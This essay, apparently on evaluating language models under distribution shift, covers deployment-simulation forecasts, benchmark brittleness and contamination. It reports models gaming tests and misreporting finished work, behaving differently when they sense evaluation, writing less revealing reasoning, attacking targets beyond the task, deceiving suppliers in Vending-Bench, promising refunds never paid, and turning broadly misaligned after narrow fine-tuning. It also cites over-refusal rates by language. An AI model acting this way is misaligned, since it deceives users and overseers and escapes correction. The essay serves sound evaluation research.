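The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, and this mostly holds from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates, so a developer could have got almost the same correlation by using the old rates instead of running a simulation.

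Williams and colleagues anticipated this comparison. Before GPT-5.4's release they registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat a baseline that simply assumes the previous model's rates will persist. The score for a forecast p, when the grader flags K of N real replies, was

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

which is lower when the forecast makes the outcome less surprising. The simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse than the baseline's (p = 0.66). A few common behaviours largely decided the average. The simulation's gain on tool results almost exactly cancelled its loss on untrue facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

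The method did better where behaviour had changed. Among the 11 categories whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer to the real rate than the previous rate was in eight. Among the other nine, it was closer in only three. Developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will change, so a forecast of a large change could be a real warning or an error like the one that affected calculator hacking.

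Deployment simulation also predicted the direction of large changes better than Challenging Prompts did in the categories both could measure. It was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the 13 cases concern extremist content, where every model had passed every challenging prompt, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change and Williams and colleagues counted it as wrong. The simulation's correct forecasts in those cases relied on very few replies. For GPT-5.4 it predicted a rise from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, or roughly one flagged reply and then two in a sample of 200,000 conversations. Without the extremism cases, the simulation's advantage is much smaller, at 9 of 10 against 7 of 10.

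A forecast can match the outcome even when the grader is inaccurate, because the same grader scores both sets of replies and would miss the same misbehaviour in each.

### Changed openings and imperfect simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed since the sample, or because the simulation does not reproduce the product accurately. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also letting GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate is then a product:

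r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The ratio r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) measures the effect of changed openings, because only the conversations differ. The ratio r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) measures the simulation's inaccuracy, because the conversations come from the same deployment. The two effects can offset each other, so if old openings halve a rate and the simulation doubles it, the forecast will be right by luck.

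Imperfect simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's own, and they have since corrected this. Tool use is harder to simulate, because a web search run today may return different results than it would have during the original conversation.

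The small effect of changed openings supports the third view, although the test was fairly mild. The models were successive versions of one product, released a few months apart, and people probably asked them for much the same things. The rates also typically varied more from week to week within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues think sampling only the most recent conversations would reduce the error.

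Vishwarupe and colleagues give a more general reason why the simulation has to be accurate. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the surrounding instructions, memory and tools, and C the users, the task and the oversight. In their example, two medical services use the same model, but one makes it ask about a patient's medicines and allergies before it answers. Testing the model alone cannot reveal this difference. They also gave three models the same instruction to help users check answers. One model's score for this rose to the maximum, while another's did not change. A developer therefore cannot assume that S will affect one model as it affected another.

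### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. If a model behaves better whenever it notices a test, its score will be misleadingly good.

A model should be less likely to recognise replayed conversations as tests, because real people wrote the messages. To measure this for GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) was being tested, and for metagaming, meaning any reasoning about how people will grade or oversee it.

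| Measure | Real use | Deployment simulation | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The ordinary tests were easy to spot, often from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations that the copy took for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

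These figures come from a favourable case, in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun. A new model has to continue from an older model's replies, and might detect that they differ from what it would have written.

### Agents and later forecasts

Simulation is harder when the model acts as an agent, which may call tools hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the second model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge then compared each simulated continuation with the real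 one. The judge mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, very close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI has since included simulations in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) calls the method "still experimental" and warns of sometimes significant biases. In its simulation of coding work, OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all the flagged behaviour was of low severity. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, considered this backsliding even if the new model was only acting more boldly. He also noted that OpenAI had used only 21 severe transcripts to check its automatic monitor.

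OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that harmful responses about mental health would fall by roughly as much. The forecasts compare two simulations, one for each model, so errors common to both largely cancel. For disallowed content, the typical error from imperfect simulation had fallen to a factor of 1.2, which supports the view that better engineering can reduce this error.

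OpenAI acknowledges in the same card that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the method too much since making them. For harassment, it forecast 56 flagged replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.5 in April, and 8.6 from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, in July. The July simulations found no significant difference between the two models in this category, so most of the gap probably comes from changes in measurement. For anyone to be able to check a forecast after release, the measurement has to stay fixed.

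OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 replies from Astra for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, compared with 73 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is too large to be chance, but there are two reasons for caution.

Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI points out that several models produced the original traffic, so the 0.76% figure is not a clean comparison. It puts more weight on a test in which a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, and reports almost identical rates of metagaming in simulation and real use. Evaluation awareness was far more common in ordinary tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found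 it in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning effort, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

Astra's advantage remained, at about 57%, when every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness was left out. But this check, like the flags, depends on what the models write in their reasoning. According to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information there, and better at controlling what it writes. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 could therefore be due to reasoning that reveals less.

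### Public conversations instead of private ones

Only the company that runs a chatbot can sample its users' conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users had agreed to the release of their conversations in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of flagged replies with those in real use.

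The estimated and real rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Within each category, ranking the models by estimated rate and by real rate gave an average correlation of 0.57. WildChat also brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use. The old conversations came from models without this fault, so an opening can provoke a failure in a new model without containing that failure.

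Williams and colleagues compared the two sources and found an average error of a factor of 1.75 with recent private conversations and 2.44 with WildChat. Using WildChat, they correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

The errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to agents, such as promising to work in the background or misreporting finished work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Long tasks with tools barely occur in WildChat, so the overlap condition fails for them and a larger sample would not help much.

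Outsiders also cannot see the full reasoning of most commercial models. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

### Rare failures

Sampling from real use does not make rare failures easier to find. If a failure occurs at rate r, a sample of N conversations will contain about k = Nr cases, give or take √k, so the relative uncertainty of the estimated rate is about 1/√k. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 conversations would contain one case on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none. Estimating the rate to within about 20% would take 25 cases, or five million conversations.

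A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. By the rule of three, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require simulating 30 million conversations.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kinds. They assumed that their search would detect any behaviour that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If the assumption holds, they could therefore rule out new behaviours above that rate. But the main evidence for the assumption is that the method would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, where it was fairly common.

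The researchers suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where failures are likely, then correcting for the imbalance. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is about doses of medicine, and all the failures occur in those conversations. If the overall failure rate is one in ten million, the rate within this group is one in 10,000, so a million conversations from it would contain about a hundred failures. This works only if developers know where to look, just as someone had to think of sorting the photographs by brightness to single out the dark ones.

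Tests built to provoke failures are therefore still necessary. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. A sample of ordinary coding tasks would probably include few such situations. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so the institute could not say how far the result would apply to real systems.

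### New tools and new uses

Old conversations represent Q only while people keep using the model in the same way. A new tool, a news event or the start of a school year can change what they ask. Williams and colleagues therefore say their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden change in what a model can do.

The sample also omitted parts of ChatGPT's existing use. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It also left out products that outside developers had built on the same models. The forecasts for ChatGPT may not hold for any of these.

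A more capable model can create new situations just by working for longer. In an account of its work on long-running models, OpenAI describes incidents that led it to pause internal use of a new model. It argues that a useful test should match real deployment in both the kinds of task and their length, and that the shorter tasks given to earlier models cannot do this. OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and found that improving a model's results on them also made it behave more safely in use.

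## Where the comparison between blurred pictures and text fails

The image experiments are the clearest evidence that a model can score well on held-out data and still fail to generalise. Applying that lesson to language models assumes that text changes between testing and use in roughly the way a photograph changes when someone blurs it. That assumption holds for only some changes to text.

If you blur a photograph of a dog at five levels, from barely noticeable to a brown smear, the right label is "dog" every time. A language model working as a shop's support assistant might receive this message: "My kettle came 20 days ago with a cracked lid. Can I have my money back?" The shop refunds damaged goods for 30 days after delivery, so the assistant should approve the refund and pass it to the staff who make payments. The assistant's held-out test consists of short requests like this one, in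 correct English. The table shows five ways of altering the request.

| Change | What the assistant receives | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | "My ketle came 20 days ago wiht a craked lid" | Approve |
| Another language | The same request in Spanish | Approve, in Spanish |
| Longer history | The same request after 40 other messages, in one of which the customer accepted a replacement | Ask about the replacement |
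| Changed policy | The same request, after the shop cut the limit to 14 days | Decline |
| Payment tool | The same request, with a tool that sends money | Check the order, then pay once |

The blurred photographs vary only in how blurred they are, whereas the five requests have little in common except that the held-out test contains nothing like them.

### Lost information and changed context

Blur replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it. This removes fine detail and can make two different photographs so alike that neither a person nor a classifier could tell them apart, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable under heavy blur. A Spanish translation of the refund request, by contrast, contains every fact in the English original. So does the version with typos, unless a typo changes the number 20, and the longer history adds information.

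Language models can lose accuracy even when a question keeps all its information. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests in ways meant to preserve their meaning. Some alterations introduced typos or extra spaces, or split, merged or removed words. Others padded the question with blank lines or quotation marks, added text such as an emotional phrase, or paraphrased the question. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy four of the eight models lost under the most harmful alteration of each type, averaged over the six tests.

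| Model | Word changes | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A language model checked samples of the altered questions and classified 99.8% of them as keeping all the crucial information. Three experts also checked samples of the riskiest changes. Missing information can therefore explain only a small part of the losses.

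But these are worst cases. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of only 2.8 points across three kinds of word change when it answered immediately, and 2.4 when it reasoned first. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may do better in ordinary use. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may lose less.

Geirhos and colleagues' experiments with unfamiliar noise showed that lost information did not fully explain models' errors on pictures either. Typos and image noise are quite similar in this respect, since both can make a familiar object or question look unfamiliar to a model while leaving enough information to identify or answer it.

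Translation is harder to compare with blur because it can change one kind of behaviour and hardly affect another. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the same sensitive requests in seven languages and published the results in the model's system card. When requests broke its rules, the model responded harmlessly at least 99.1% of the time in every language, with the lowest rate in English. It refused innocent requests on sensitive topics 0.37% of the time in English, 1.09% in Arabic and 1.06% in Hindi. These rates are low, but testing only in English would have underestimated unnecessary refusals in Arabic by a factor of about three.

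If a policy changes or the assistant gets a new tool, the same customer message can require a different response. The closest equivalent in images would be a photograph that stays the same while its correct label changes. A test that varies only the customer's wording would miss this kind of shift, however many wordings it included.

### A severity dial for typos

A tester can vary the number of typos in a text much as they can vary the blur in a picture of a dog. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports tests in several languages with typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. On school mathematics problems, the Qwen models' average score fell from about 40 without typos to about 27 at 70%. On natural language inference, their results hardly changed at 10%. As with corrupted pictures, the damage depended on the task as well as the severity.

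Adding more typos does not always cause more errors. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports tests of six models on three kinds of change to French text, each at two intensities. At the higher intensity, keyboard typos did the most harm, lowering accuracy by 0.9 to 4.0 points. But Gemma 3 27B lost less accuracy at the higher intensity than at the lower one, even though it gave the correct answers lower probabilities. Saxena and colleagues saw a similar reversal with glass blur. Measuring only accuracy can hide this change in probabilities, which would matter to a shop that sends uncertain cases to its staff.

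Romanou and colleagues also varied the number of alterations in each question. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added more typos. Extra spaces and blank lines had small, irregular effects, while quotation marks caused sharper drops when there were many.

A tester could adjust the time limit in the refund policy, but the right answer would change abruptly. Cutting the limit from 30 days to 21 doesn't change the answer for a 20-day-old kettle, but cutting it to 19 reverses it. A conversation can be longer or shorter, but 39 irrelevant messages may matter less than the one in which the customer accepted a replacement. A payment tool is either available or not, although its spending limit could vary. Testers can therefore infer little about one setting from results at another, and they have to choose the cases that matter.

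Researchers can still measure how far real prompts have shifted once they have collected them. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. They compared prompts from different periods, user groups and places using MAUVE, a measure on which values near 0 indicate a large difference. The average was 0.54 between prompts written a few months apart and 0.05 between prompts from different places, so prompts differed much more by place than over time.

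To see whether such differences mattered, they fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from one setting and tested them on prompts from another. They also fine-tuned a second copy of each base model on data that included the new setting, and GPT-4o judged which copy answered the same prompts better. The copy fine-tuned without the new setting lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the settings were different groups of users.

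The 73% that Seegmiller and Preum call a performance loss is the share of comparisons a model lost, not a drop in accuracy. A model can lose most comparisons by a small margin and still give acceptable answers. Two equally good models would each lose about half, or a little less if some comparisons end in ties. For example, a model trained on prompts from months 0 to 3 lost 53% of its comparisons on prompts from month 7 and tied 15%. With that many ties, a model as good as its opponent would have lost about 42%.

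The gap between groups of users is harder to dismiss. Each group took both roles in turn, so any advantage from one group having better training data would largely have cancelled out in the average. But people often repeat themselves, so some of the winning copies may have trained on prompts nearly identical to the test prompts.

### When rewording changes the right answer

The blurred photographs in ImageNet-C could keep their original labels, but rewording a question can change its correct answer. For example, adding "today" to "Can I have my money back?" may change which answer is correct.

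If a share e of the rewritten questions no longer match their recorded answers, a model that answers everything correctly will appear to lose 100e points. Romanou and colleagues estimate that 0.2% of questions overall are damaged in this way, which would produce an average false loss of about 0.2 points. If 5% were damaged, the false loss would be five points, as large as many of the losses researchers report.

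This may be one reason why studies of paraphrase disagree. In the table above, paraphrases by GPT-4o lowered most models' scores by less than a point. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports losses of 6 to 10 points on school science questions for two models with seven billion parameters. Those two models also wrote the paraphrases, and small models may be more likely than GPT-4o to change a question's meaning by accident. Romanou and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o makes questions easier by putting them into more standard language. Some paraphrases in the tests of the smaller models also turned a wrong answer into a right one.

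An ordinary held-out test contains one wording of each question, so it cannot separate difficult questions from sensitivity to wording. Romanou and colleagues separate them with repeated versions. Let pᵢ be the share of the versions of question i that a model answers correctly. Then

V_item = the variance of pᵢ across questions,

V_prompt = the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) across questions,

brittleness = V_prompt / (V_item + V_prompt).

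Suppose one assistant approves 80% of valid refund requests however they are worded and never approves the rest. Another approves each request in 80% of its wordings. Both are right 80% of the time, and V_item and V_prompt add up to 0.16 for each. The first assistant has a brittleness of 0 because its failures depend only on the request, while the second has a brittleness of 1 because its failures depend only on the wording. A shop could list the requests the first assistant fails to approve, but a customer of the second might succeed by rewording the request.

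Brittleness was about one half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. Each model answered each version only once, so some of this variation may come from randomness in its answers rather than from the wording.

Some researchers change the right answer deliberately and calculate the new one. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of replacing the numbers in school mathematics problems. Errors of logic, as opposed to arithmetic, rose by about six percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and by about one point for GPT-4o, but fell by two points for two other small models. The new problems needed no fresh labelling because a program can calculate their answers, but few refund requests can be decided by a formula.

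Changing the format of a question can also change the task. *LANTERN* (2026) describes tests that, among other changes, added "All of the above" to the options in multiple-choice questions. A model then has to consider how the options relate to one another as well as whether each is true. When the structure of the answers changed, Gemma 2 2B lost about 12% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while scores on another test, MMLU-Pro, changed very little.

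An answer can become wrong even when the customer's wording stays the same. The essay *What Distribution Shift Looks Like in Everyday LLM Use* gives the example of someone asking what documents a regulation requires, where the correct answer depends on which version is in force. Similarly, if the shop leaves its new 14-day limit out of the assistant's instructions, even an assistant that interpreted the message perfectly would give the wrong answer. A later section discusses what can be estimated when the text omits such a variable.

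### Changes that look ordinary

Someone who checks the shop's photographs would notice a blurred picture of a dog, and a simple program could measure the blur and reject the picture. The shop could also detect messages that are in Spanish or have many typos. But a message about a cracked kettle looks the same before and after the shop changes its policy, so neither a reader nor a filter that sees only the message could tell that the old answer is now wrong.

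Even visible changes can look less serious than they are. Quotation marks or blank lines around a question would hardly slow a person down, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points under the most harmful padding. Appearance is an unreliable guide with pictures too, since mild glass blur harmed vision-language models more than strong darkening did. So the comparison between pictures and text holds better here than one might expect, at least for changes to a message's surface.

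For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k, a widely used public test of school mathematics. They then showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8k and one from GSM1k, and rewarded them for finding the new one. The participants succeeded 21.8% of the time, and chance could easily explain the difference from the 20% expected from guessing. Although people could not reliably pick out the new problems, some language models scored up to eight points lower on them.

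A model's output often does not show that the model has failed, either. ResNet-152 labelled noisy pictures "bottle" in the same format it used for correct labels. An assistant can likewise apply the old refund policy in fluent, polite prose, and a customer who does not know the new policy would have no reason to question the answer.

### Failures that nobody scored

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list, such as ImageNet's thousand categories. Any answer without the dog's label counts as an error. The support assistant can write anything. It might correctly approve the refund but also invent a telephone number, reveal another customer's address or promise a voucher that does not exist. All these replies would pass a test that checks only whether the assistant approved the refund.

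Most studies of typos and paraphrases avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions, which make a language model behave like a classifier. These studies measure one kind of error precisely, but they cannot show whether a misspelled request makes an assistant more likely to invent a telephone number.

When an assistant has a payment tool, its actions can also differ from what it says. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a trial in which a Claude model running a vending machine promised refunds that it never processed. Someone who graded only its messages to customers would have rated the service as good.

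Andon Labs (2026), in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, describes a simulation in which each model started with $500 and a vending machine and had one simulated year to make as much money as possible. Over six runs each, GPT-6 Sol averaged a final balance of $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. All three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. None of this was visible in the final balances, and some of the deception may have raised them. Andon Labs found it only by examining what the models had done.

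These results come from a simulation in which the model was told to make money, so they do not give a rate for ordinary support work. They do show why adding a tool to the refund assistant requires a new scoring method as well as new test cases. The shop would have to check the payment record, the amount and the recipient. Access to money might also change how the model behaves in general, which the next section discusses under conditional policies.

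Open-ended output also leads to the opposite mistake, in which a test marks good work as wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems from public projects. A model reads a bug report and writes a fix, and hidden automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

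In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description did not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the 500, so even a perfect programmer might have scored well below 100%. An image classifier can also be scored against a wrong label, but it is not marked wrong for expressing the right label in an unexpected way.

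### What a leaked test measures

The blurred dog is out of distribution only if the classifier's training pictures were all clear. That was easy to check for ImageNet, but blurred pictures are no longer out of distribution for models trained on web collections, which is why Li and colleagues built LAION-C. It is even harder to tell what is out of distribution for a language model, because developers train on trillions of words and often do not publish them. Perhaps nobody outside the company knows whether the training data contained misspelled refund requests in Spanish or the questions in a public test.

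Contamination breaks a held-out test even for the training distribution, because some of the items are no longer unseen. Suppose a model would answer a share a of fresh questions correctly. If a share c of the test has leaked into its training data, and it answers those questions correctly with probability m, its expected score is

(1 − c)a + cm.

With a = 70%, c = 20% and m = 95%, the score is 75%, so the model appears five percentage points better than it is, even before any shift occurs. A larger test would only measure the inflated 75% more precisely.

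Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k to measure this inflation, matching it to GSM8k in the number of steps and the size of the answers. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new problems were probably no harder, unlike the pictures in the second ImageNet test. Models in the Phi and Mistral families mostly did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k, while the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both.

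Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8k test also tended to have a larger gap between their GSM8k and GSM1k scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that some had partly memorised the test. But memorisation did not account for all of their ability. Phi-2, for example, scored six points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems.

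The leading models may have scored equally on both tests because their developers removed the older test from the training data more carefully, or because the models had learned enough mathematics that memorised answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, so newer models may have been trained on it.

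The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how contamination and bad grading can combine. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the benchmark's problems. All three, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one of these, the grading tests required a parameter missing from the description, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning.

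Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 points on a 500-problem test. The best published score had risen by only six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI did not calculate how much of that rise came from memorised information, but it concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the test. It recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

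### Near copies and held-out questions

Removing exact copies of a test from the training data is not enough, because questions that pose the same task in other words can remain. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such duplicates in all of Olmo 3's published post-training data and 1% of its published pretraining data. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a test based on programming competitions. The best standard filter, which looks for shared wording, removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

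They then measured the effect on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, for which they had found no duplicates in the data they searched. They split its questions into two halves of 125 and wrote four near copies of each question in one half. These 500 items replaced 5% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half that had not been copied than the same models trained without the near copies. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model without near copies got worse during training.

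The questions in that other half were held out in the ordinary sense, since the fine-tuning data contained neither them nor copies of them. The models still scored higher on them, because they had practised the same kind of puzzle. Such a score may accurately measure skill at MuSR puzzles but be misleading about reasoning in general. The evidence that it is misleading is weaker. Scores on a related test of detective stories mostly stayed flat, but Olmo 3 was close to guessing on that test, so an improvement might not have shown. In a separate experiment, training on near copies of MBPP problems raised Olmo 3's score on a different programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%, so such practice can also build a broader skill.

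### Does broad training cover most uses?

If a model has trained on nearly everything people ask, few requests will be new to it. Spiesberger and colleagues raise this as a fundamental objection to their own research. Developers could bring all common tasks into the training distribution, and users might not care whether a model generalises beyond it. By this argument, the kettle request is ordinary in any language and with any number of typos, because the training data include many complaints, translations and spelling mistakes.

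Several results fit this view. The leading models in 2024 did as well on new school mathematics problems as on the public test, and Claude Opus 4.6's response to harmful requests hardly depended on the language. In Tong and colleagues' route experiment, a small number of longer examples largely fixed a failure that more data of the original kind had not fixed.

Others think that broad training hides gaps without closing them. In *Can Transformer Models Generalize via In-Context Learning Beyond Pretraining Data?*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on simulated mathematical functions. The models could learn a new function from examples in the prompt if it came from a family they had trained on, but they failed in various ways on functions from other families. Yadlowsky and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn from examples may depend more on what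 their training data covers than on a broad ability to generalise.

People on both sides can accept that finding and still disagree about how much of real use lies outside the training data. One difficulty is that changes can occur together. The five changes to the refund request can each be present or absent, which gives 32 possible situations, including the original request. Training data might include plenty of Spanish messages, long conversations and payment tools but very few cases with all three. Surface changes, at least, can do much more harm together than alone. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of alterations to the questions of one test, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-8B, fell by up to about 45%, far more than under any single alteration.

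Seegmiller and Preum's results also give some reason to doubt the optimistic view. Their base models had already trained on a broad range of text, but fine-tuning on prompts from the right group of users still gave a large advantage in direct comparisons. The choice of later training data therefore still mattered after broad pretraining, at least for models of up to 14 billion parameters. Their study does not show how often the losing answers were bad enough to matter.

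The dispute is also about what counts as familiar. Pretraining data cannot contain a refund policy that the shop wrote last week, but they can contain many examples of people applying a written rule to a case. The request under the new policy is therefore out of distribution if described by its content, but not if described by the skill it requires. Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them affects whether a success counts as generalisation or as performance on familiar material.

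Spiesberger and colleagues accept that broad coverage may be enough for many practical purposes, but they argue that developers who rely on it should say openly that the usual separation between training and test data no longer holds. They also argue that filling in between known examples, even perfectly, may not be the same as handling something new.

Training on known failures can make the remaining gaps harder to see. For example, BERT still made errors on passive sentences after McCoy and colleagues trained it on examples like those in HANS. If a developer keeps adding the cases that tests expose, scores will improve whether the model has learned the general rule or only those cases. To tell which it has learned, someone has to deliberately keep a kind of input out of training, which requires control over the data or at least full knowledge of it.

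## Models whose behaviour changes outside the trained setting

When blur makes a classifier mislabel a dog, the classifier has become worse at recognising what the picture shows. A language model can instead keep all the skill that a test measured and use it differently in another setting. The refund assistant, for example, might explain the policy perfectly but, once it has a payment tool, send money to people it knows are not owed any. Scores on a test of skill on P can hold steady or rise while behaviour like this gets worse on Q.

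### Narrow training with wide effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code. In the training examples, users asked for help with Python programs, and the answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. The fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes.

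Suppose the researchers had kept a tenth of the coding examples as a held-out test. The fine-tuned model would have done well, because it had learned to write code like the code in the training set. A security check of its answers would have found the flaws in the code but not the model's praise of Nazis, because the test would have contained only coding requests.

A better score on the trained task can be a sign of worse behaviour elsewhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on narrow sets of bad advice, such as risky financial tips. In most cases, the lower a model's loss on the trained task, the more harmful its answers to other questions. The researchers tried different schedules for the size of the training steps, but found none that taught the task equally well and led to clearly better behaviour elsewhere. A developer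 who kept the version with the best held-out score would therefore tend to keep one of the most misaligned.

The training data need not be obviously bad either. Zhang and colleagues also used answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), also by Betley and colleagues, reports that training a model on outdated names for birds made it behave as if it were living in the 19th century. Its answers to held-out bird questions would again have looked normal, because they would have used outdated names, as the training data did. To notice the problem, someone would have had to ask about something other than birds, such as what year it was.

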